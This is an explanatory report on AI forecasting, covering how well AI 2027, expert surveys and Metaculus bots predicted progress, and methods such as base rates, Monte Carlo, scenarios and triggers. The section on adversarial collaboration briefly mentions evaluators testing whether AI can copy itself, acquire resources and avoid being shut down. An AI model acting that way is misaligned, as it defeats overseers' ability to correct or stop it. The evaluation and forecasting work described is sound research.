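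These averages cover very different results. In the story, AI systems improve from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but real systems reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the story, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The leading company's American rivals were also closer behind it than in the story, by up to two months instead of three to nine, according to the AI Futures Project.

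The grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown on the project's published graph, but that graph contained an error. They grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model behind the graph.

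Todd still counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. He adds that the story follows the timeline its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median, so even a perfectly calibrated team should have expected events to happen somewhat later than in the story.

### Dates that passed

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2024 Elon Musk said that AGI would be reached "next year". Both dates passed, as Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) recounts. Anthropic officially forecast in March 2025 that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast is still open, though Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* is sceptical of the date.

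Amodei forecast when AI would write 90% of code but didn't say whose code he meant. A leading AI laboratory will reach 90% long before the software industry does, so a forecast like this can be a year late or badly wrong depending on whose code one counts.

Grading a vague forecast also takes more judgment, so similar forecasts about the same year can get different grades. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that prediction as a miss. *AI 2027* described AI systems functioning "more like employees" in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage as fairly accurate.

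Overestimates of AI progress go back to the field's beginnings. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A later overestimate came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who thought hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outdo them.

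Simon, Newell and Hinton were wrong in a different way from the superforecasters of 2022. Simon and Newell had working programs but no decades-long record of measurements to extrapolate, so they had to guess how hard the remaining problems were. Hinton judged AI's skill at reading scans, but radiologists do much else.

### The survey that looked prescient

In 2016 Katja Grace, who later led AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. After ChatGPT appeared, Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later. The researchers correctly forecast 2023 for AI that could write a high school history essay.

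Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same wording. This time nine milestones came earlier than the researchers expected and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met five of the milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027.

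Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for a problem of that difficulty, such as five years for something fairly hard, instead of estimating a date. If the event came in 2021, this habit would make their 2016 forecasts look prescient and their 2022 forecasts look foolish. If everyone had answered this way, the forecast dates should have moved six years later between the two surveys. The median shift was three years, which suggests a mixture of habit and real estimation.

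### Forecasts chosen after the event

The 2016 survey would make a good story on its own, but Grace repeated it. Forecasts that get attention for being right or wrong can give a misleading picture of accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people each pick at random one of the next 20 years for a breakthrough that does happen in that period. About 50 will name the right year, and journalists will want to interview them afterwards. *What 2026 Looks Like* also gets much of its attention because so much of it came true. Collecting famous failures can mislead in the same way. AI Forecast Ledger grades the most publicized predictions and had settled five by September 2026. Only one was correct, the prediction about the Olympiad gold medal. Highly publicized predictions tend to be extreme, so this record shows little about ordinary forecasters.

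The safeguard is to fix a list of forecasts in advance and count all of them, as the institute and AI Digest did. Even then, a tally made partway through the year will contain too many underestimates. If a forecaster predicts that a score will reach 30% by December, we may learn as early as March that her forecast was too low, but we can't learn that it was too high until December. This affects Todd's tally from October, although a forecast of 32% is too low whatever happens later if the score is already 94%.

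Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 give a fairer test because she stated probabilities for tasks of very different difficulty. In January she chose ten tasks, five with an 80% chance of AI doing them by the end of the year and five with a 20% chance. She scored them in mid-August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had clearly finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad. It had arguably also made a simple visual novel and produced publishable mathematics. It was still far from planning a wedding for 100 guests.

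Cotra's probabilities imply that AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, and three or four by mid-August if the odds of success are steady through the year. The count alone therefore fits her forecasts quite well. She judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but she based this more on how far AI was ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, and how close it had come to milestones in other areas, than on the count.

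### When AI does the forecasting

Since 2024, Metaculus has run contests in which AI bots answer the same questions as ten professional forecasters. It compares the combined forecast of the ten best bots with that of the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. The bots averaged −20 in the second quarter of 2025, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. In the spring of 2026 they averaged −1.25, according to Metaculus (2026).

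*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a difference far too small to tell from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

On ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, several AI systems are now statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the human scores come from 2024, and the institute has to adjust them to compare people with AI systems that answered different questions two years later. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in the past. The institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable with time and has planned a new round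 with superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* cites two predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, expected it to take 10 to 15 years. The economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, which was much closer.

Most of these questions are resolved within months. A typical one from the spring was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters put extra weight on nothing changing, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice on most subjects, but roughly the same reasoning led superforecasters to give the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance.

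*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists kinds of question on which this skill may not carry over. One kind is the conditional question, which asks what will happen if something else happens first, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Most forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone are conditional in this way.

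Causal questions are even harder. Democrats might win because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after their victory wouldn't show that they caused it, and nobody can rerun the election to check. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

Alexander's last category is AI progress, which he calls an anomaly because methods that work well on other topics seem to fail on it. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Some experts he consulted doubt that AI is a special case. Older data from Metaculus suggest a modest difference between AI and other topics. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based on past frequencies. The site beat the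 formula by 1.25 points on 1,373 questions of all kinds, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may just have been harder.

Forecasts about the distant future have almost no track record. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere (2023) argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-range questions. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved soon enough to be scored.

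### What does a good record test?

Epoch AI found that respondents to the 2025 survey who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected this later. Similarly, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Scores a year ahead depend on today's level and the pace of the trend, and people with very different views of the 2030s can agree on both. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much a high score shows.

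Revenue is a closer measure of usefulness, and its growth counts against the view that people will be slow to pay for AI. But Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now. Yearly revenue of $100 billion is only about 0.3% of the US economy, so the revenue growth and the small economic effect both fit a technology that is spreading quickly from a very small base.

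The grade for *AI 2027* covers events up to the middle of 2026. The scenario's distinctive claim is that AI will then take over its own development and go from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year, mostly in 2027. The finding that events have run at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore a test of the trends it started from, and a weak test of the AI-driven acceleration it predicts.

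Respondents to the 2025 survey were within one percentage point on FrontierMath. The benchmark's problems have known answers, so the respondents' accuracy was not evidence about whether AI could prove theorems that nobody had proved. A forecasting record can test a mechanism only after the mechanism has begun to operate. For example, trend forecasters could have built up an excellent record until 2024 without learning anything about AI systems that reason at length.

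The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

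## Which forecasting methods suit each kind of uncertainty?

Governments and companies have to plan with forecasts that nobody has been able to check. The best way to handle the uncertainty in a forecast depends on its source. Running more simulations won't fix a wrong equation, and writing a scenario is a poor substitute for measuring something that can be measured.

### Measuring the numbers that matter

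When people accept a model but are unsure of its parameters, they usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, as the AI Futures Project and Thomas Kwa both do. The simulation takes very little computing. Most of the work is in choosing a range for each parameter, because somebody has to judge how wrong it could be, and the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters.

A quicker method is to put the average value of each parameter into the model and run it once. This fails when a parameter could span many orders of magnitude. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" for chains of conditional probabilities, and the same problem affects forecasts of dates. Suppose full automation of AI research needs either 100 times today's effective compute or 100 million times, and a forecaster thinks the two equally likely. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the wait is 1.8 years in the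 first case and 7.2 in the second. The average requirement is about 50 million times today's level, which takes 6.9 years to reach. A forecaster who uses the average therefore almost ignores the first case, whereas a simulation includes both.

The next step is to vary one parameter at a time and see how far the forecast date moves. Usually a few parameters account for most of the movement, and they deserve most of the research. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast went wrong mainly on one such parameter, algorithmic progress, which was the part she had worked on least.

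Sometimes the parameter that matters most is one that nobody can measure. In the AI Futures Model it was the factor that says whether doublings of the time horizon get easier. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues shifted most of their weight to a quantity that people can observe, "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The simplest version has three parameters. It assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady pace until AI can replace the programmers:

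$$t = d \times \log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Here $u$ is today's uplift, $U$ is the uplift at which a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, and $d$ is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for $u$, 20 for $U$ and five months for $d$. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Wait from August 2026 |
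|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| The finish line is 32 instead of 20 | 25 months |
| The doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 months |
| Today's uplift is 4 instead of 2 | 13 months |
| Today's uplift is 1.2 instead of 2 | 33 months |
| Today's uplift is 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 months |

The forecasters disagreed about whether an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year or more than a hundred. With uplift, the threshold hardly matters, and the largest uncertainty is about the current value. All the values in the table have some support. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April, which is probably too high. Better studies could narrow this range within months, but no study could do that for the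 time horizon an automated coder would need.

Direct measurement is also difficult. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have nearly stopped measuring time horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and time. Uplift studies need people who will work without AI, and they get harder to find as AI gets more useful. But the alternative is to infer performance inside AI labs from benchmarks, and in Naam's case this overstated the time horizon at OpenAI by a factor of 33.

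Frequent updating takes less effort. The AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts every quarter. In April 2026, Eli Lifland moved his median for automated coding from early 2032 to mid-2030 after shortening his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. A forecaster who updates this often finds a wrong parameter quickly, but her forecasts also reflect every fluctuation in her own judgement. One forecaster commenting on the AI Futures Project's April update corrected a stated position after looking at the numbers again, and said these views "aren't that stable on reflection".

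More data doesn't always narrow a forecast. The AI Futures Project said that a year of new results should, on average, reduce the uncertainty about when coding will be automated. But if the results are disappointing, the likely dates move into years when computing power and staff grow more slowly, which widens the range.

False precision is fairly easy to spot when a forecaster names a month for an event many years away or gives a single value for a parameter she guessed. Comparing her interval with her past revisions can also reveal it. Lifland's median moved by about a year and a half in one quarter, though the model's equations hadn't changed, so anyone who puts a margin of six months either side of a date for automated coding is assuming far more stability than these forecasts have shown.

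### Why not average the dates?

In the work-year example, the scaling forecaster expects AI to do a work-year of programming in April 2029, or June 2030 at the latest, and the bottleneck forecaster expects it in 2040. Someone who trusts the first forecast 70% and the second 30% could average the dates with those weights and get August 2032, but neither forecaster expects it that year. If the scaling forecaster is right, AI will have been doing such work for more than two years by August 2032, and if the bottleneck forecaster is right, it will still be about eight years from doing it. A company that prepared for 2032 would either be too late or have spent its money too early.

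Averaging probabilities instead of dates avoids this because the combined forecast keeps two peaks, one before mid-2030 and one around 2040. A report of the forecast should show both, since a median or mean hides them. If every contributing model assigns little probability to the combined date, someone has averaged the wrong quantity.

The weights are a weak point because they are judgements based on little data. In August each of the AI Futures Project's forecasters weighted three methods, which were based on coding uplift, time horizons and company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him basically the same date, and became slightly more confident. But agreement between methods is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed, and these three used the same underlying model, with parameters he had chosen for each. Lifland and colleagues concede that they may have unconsciously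 favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own parameters.

Conditional forecasts separate the rival views. An interviewer could ask the bottleneck forecaster when AI would do a work-year of programming if it turned out to be as good at deciding what a program should do as at writing it. If she says 2029, the two sides disagree only about that skill, and both know what to study. The method takes few resources, but people have to reason carefully from a view they reject, and nobody can score a conditional forecast whose condition never comes true.

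Conditional questions also make forecasts more useful to people who have to act on them. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change that chance. Sempere had a similar complaint about Metaculus's early AI questions. One was about how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030, and hardly anyone's decision depended on the answer.

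A forecaster who wants to know which view is right should look for the observation on which the views' predictions differ most, even if another would get more attention. Suppose she trusts two views equally, and a new record on some benchmark next year has a 90% chance under the scaling view and an 80% chance under the bottleneck view. A record would raise her trust in the scaling view only from 50% to 53%. Suppose also that AI has a 70% chance of succeeding at half of a set of messy, loosely specified projects under the scaling view and a 20% chance under the bottleneck view. Success would raise her trust in the scaling view from 50% to 78%, and failure would lower it to 27%.

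In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree look for such observations together. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all experts in the subject, gave it a 20% chance, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. The institute had them discuss their reasons and search for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

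Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the worried group 40%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that the institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

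That is a discouraging result, but the question was unusually hard to test early. Disputes about capabilities should be easier to test, because a scaling forecaster and a bottleneck forecaster expect different things within a year or two. They still have to pick an observation that bears on their disagreement, and Tadepalli thinks METR's report on Anthropic did not provide one.

### Seventy years without success

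A forecaster with no model she trusts can start from a base rate, meaning how often this sort of thing has happened before. Nobody has built AGI in the 70 years since AI became a field at a Dartmouth workshop in 1956. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century, gives a way to estimate the chance that the next attempt succeeds even when every earlier one has failed. Tom Davidson applied a version of it to AI for Open Philanthropy in 2021.

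Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in $m$. Each failure makes success look a little harder, and after $n$ failures the rule puts the next year's chance at $1/(m+n)$. The chance of failing that year is therefore $(m+n-1)/(m+n)$, and the chance of failing again the year after is $(m+n)/(m+n+1)$. When the forecaster multiplies $k$ such fractions, nearly everything cancels, which leaves a chance of at least one success in the next $k$ years of

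$$P = \frac{k}{m+n+k-1}$$

A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives a 5.6% (10/179) chance of AGI in the next ten years, and a first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives 2.6% (10/379).

These figures leave out nearly everything people know about AI. They would be the same if the best AI systems still struggled to recognise a cat. Applied in 1980, after 24 years of failure, the rule with a first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives a 7.5% chance of AGI in the following decade, a higher chance than it gives for the next decade now.

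The rule also depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting calendar years is convenient but ignores the enormous growth in research effort since 1956. If effort doubles every ten years, the next decade will contain about as much research as the whole history of the field. A forecaster who divides past research into 70 equal parcels should then expect 70 more by 2036, compared with only ten more attempts when counting calendar years. If the first parcel had a 1 in 100 chance of success, the forecast probability of success by 2036 rises from 5.6% to 29%. At 1 in 300, it rises from 2.6% to 16%.

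Still, the base rate is a useful starting point. Someone who begins at 5.6% and ends at 50% is treating the evidence as 17 times more likely if AGI is coming within ten years than if it isn't. To reach 50% from 2.6%, the evidence would have to be 37 times more likely. Trends in test scores and the results in mathematics may well be that strong, but the calculation makes that assumption explicit. A forecaster who gives AGI only a 0.1% chance by 2036 also needs positive evidence against it, because a record of failure alone doesn't justify a number that low.

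### Extrapolate the scores or study the task?

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, estimates the computation needed to match human abilities instead of the years it will take. The human brain is proof that a physical system can do what people do, and it runs on about $10^{15}$ operations per second, or about $10^{24}$ over thirty years. The largest training runs had passed that total by about 2023. For most tasks, developers can also supply as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. In his view, they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found using at most about $10^{45}$ operations.

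Erdil estimates that people have already used between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ operations on AI. He assumes they are equally likely to find a good enough algorithm for human-level AI at each power of ten between that total and $10^{45}$. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, a chance of roughly 16–20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which leaves about 10% by 2030. He adds that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running it.

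Erdil contrasts this with the more common method of extrapolating from what AI can already do. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, and it contained no programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering. Extending it to 2025 would have missed what AI became known for. Erdil makes the same objection to Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on the economy. Acemoglu took the 20% of work that language models could affect, assumed that companies would find it worth automating 23% of that, and multiplied by the savings. This gave a gain of less than 1% over ten years, which Erdil finds reasonable for a slightly better version of 2024's AI but not for whatever exists in 2034.

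Erdil concludes that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, while reasoning about difficulty works much better for tasks that it can't do at all. Mathematics in 2026 gives some support to this. Other researchers had treated a need for scientific skill as protection against automation by language models. Erdil predicted the reverse, because evolution gave people especially efficient algorithms for seeing and moving but not for scientific reasoning. But his method is better for predicting the order in which tasks will be automated than the dates. The dates depend on an extremely rough upper limit on the number of operations needed to find a good algorithm. If that limit is $10^{36}$ instead of $10^{45}$, and people have used $10^{28}$ so far, the chance of finding one by 2030 rises from 18% to 38%.

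### Did Lifland's widening help?

Forecasters who have a model but don't fully trust it usually widen its forecast by hand. Eli Lifland did this in December 2025, when he moved the AI Futures Model's median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032. He was allowing for undiscovered mistakes and for a possible data shortage, which the model left out. He also moved the 90th percentile, the date by which he was 90% sure the milestone would be reached, from 2062 to 2085.

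He had also departed from the project's previous model, which put superhuman programmers in December 2028, by keeping his own median at 2030. By the end of 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate. He made a similar but smaller adjustment again in August 2026. His colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

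In November, all the project's forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone than automated coding, would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the model's forecast of late 2030 was already too late, and Lifland's adjustment increased the error. The 23 years he added to the far end of the range did nothing to prepare anyone for an early arrival. But the milestone hasn't arrived and the November forecast may be wrong. If progress stalls in 2027, his longer range will look justified.

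The adjustment failed mainly because it went in one direction, while a flawed model can predict progress that is either too fast or too slow. Lifland had just seen bugs make a model's predictions too fast, so it was natural to expect the next mistake to be of the same kind. Unknown obstacles are also easier to imagine than unknown shortcuts. Kokotajlo moved his date back by a year that December, but he also raised the chances of both very early and very late dates, which is a better response when you don't know what is wrong.

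A forecaster can make this adjustment more systematic by deciding how much she trusts her model and what she would believe without it. Suppose the model gives a milestone a 60% chance within ten years, she trusts the model 80%, and she would otherwise use the base rate of 5.6%. Her forecast is then $0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 5.6\%$, or 49%. If she trusts the model only 50%, it is 33%. If her fallback is instead the 29% that comes from counting research rather than years, the two forecasts become 54% and 44%. The fallback matters more as her trust in the model falls, so she should state it along with the forecast.

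A forecast can also be too wide. One that runs from next year to the end of the century is almost impossible to refute and gives a planner very little to work with. If a forecaster can't name any event in the next two years that would surprise her, her range is too wide.

### Scenarios, triggers and choices that hold up

Planners often have to prepare for events whose probability nobody can state. Military planners, for example, plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues recommended that officials treat AGI the same way, by choosing scenarios to prepare for instead of asking when it will arrive. The scenarios should be plausible, important and hard to cope with, and officials should especially choose ones nobody has prepared for.

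*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of this kind, and its reception shows one way the method fails. Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would come in 2027. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note explaining that 2027 had been only their most likely year, and that a long tail of late dates put their medians somewhat later.

A detailed scenario can still be a forecasting tool. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. If that pace holds, automated coding arrives in mid-2027, while a pace of 60% would delay it to early 2028. This method works only while events follow the scenario. Sempere warns that scenario planning could be worse than ordinary forecasting when nobody has thought of the right hypothesis, because scenario writers may assume even more strongly that they know roughly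 how events will unfold, and may have no way of noticing that none of their scenarios is any good.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a partial remedy called dark speculation. One team writes detailed accounts of disasters that have never happened, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. The teams then repeat the process. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate the cost of a car bomb that spreads caesium-137 over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, time of day and wind. Each round of dark speculation adds some previously unimagined events, and keeping the teams independent stops the writers from estimating the risk of their own scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues support the idea with a mathematical model rather than a trial. Their method concerns disasters, but a similar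 exercise could cover sudden advances in capability, with researchers describing possible breakthroughs and forecasters estimating the odds.

Planners can use warning signs, or triggers, to decide when to drop an assumption. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise any scenario in which AGI is a long way off if AI systems either complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Writing down a trigger in advance makes it harder to explain the event away afterwards.

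Both triggers would be hard to check today. METR's tasks are far too short for the first, so someone would have to build much longer ones. The second depends on figures about automated research that companies hold internally. Anthropic has published a graph of how much of its research AI handles at each level of automation, which Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast. But Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to publish such figures unless others do too, since the figures could attract regulators or help competitors. They suggest that companies agree on common measurements and that monitoring happen much more often than once a year.

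Different decisions can have different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base safety measures on what AI systems can do, and help for workers on observed job losses and productivity changes. They would keep investing in innovation whatever the timeline.

Some choices make sense under almost any forecast. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. Longer tests of AI ability avoid both problems. If automated coding is close, the tests will give warning, and if it is decades away, they will show which model of progress is right. But choices that work under almost any forecast are seldom the best ones for the future that actually arrives.

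A stricter rule, which economists call maximin, is to pick the option with the least bad worst case. *Knightian Uncertainty*, from Harvard Law School, describes why this rule is tempting when people can list the outcomes but not their probabilities. It works poorly for AI because people can't list all the outcomes, and at least one option's worst case always depends on how inventive the person imagining it is.

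### Should forecasters state probabilities at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases, deriving it from a trusted theory, or appealing to her own judgement. For extinction by AI, there are no similar cases to count and no theory like the physics that lets astronomers estimate the danger from asteroids. That leaves judgement, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

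Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't make such estimates reliable, because ordinary scoring can't detect errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. A judge using Metaculus's logarithmic score would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better one scores higher. Narayanan and Kapoor also question the legitimacy of basing policy on such estimates, because a government that restricts the release of AI systems burdens people and owes them a reason they can examine. They don't object to companies using such estimates or researchers studying them.

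This applies only partly to forecasts of capabilities. Forecasts of test scores and time horizons can draw on years of past cases and be checked against next year's results. Forecasts of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive fall in between, because they can draw on trends but not on any earlier case. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies most directly to dates based on the computing power of the brain, such as Cotra's and Erdil's, because they consider the assumptions behind those estimates far weaker than those astronomers make about asteroids.

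Hickman (2024), who disclosed a job at Metaculus, replied on behalf of forecasters in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman argues that probabilities for unique and distant events are useful, including for policy, and that they complement scenarios. Hickman also argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can see who is consistently right. The accountability argument is weak for extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts, but strong for AI progress. The AI Futures Project had published its odds of a 1.7-fold speed-up, so everyone could see in November how surprised it ought to be. If it had said only that the pace was highly uncertain, nobody would have looked for the mistake.

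Part of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by a probability. Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, says some people report what their own model implies, without allowing for gaps in it, while others first lower their confidence to allow for things they can't conceive of. In Ngo's example, someone asked 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have compared every science then known and still missed computer science. When someone who reports only what their model implies says "90%", a listener who expects that allowance to be included takes it as a claim to know the future impossibly well, and the two argue about that instead of about AI. Ngo says this happened repeatedly in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

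His advice is to describe the model where possible, and to say how a number would change with a different allowance for the unknown. A forecaster who follows it might say that in most runs of her model, AI does all AI research in 2027 if METR's estimate is right, that she gives the model about even odds of being right, and that without it she would guess the 2030s. Lifland comes close to this by publishing the model's date beside his own and explaining the difference. Readers of his December forecast could therefore see that the extra year and a half came from his judgement, and could leave it out.
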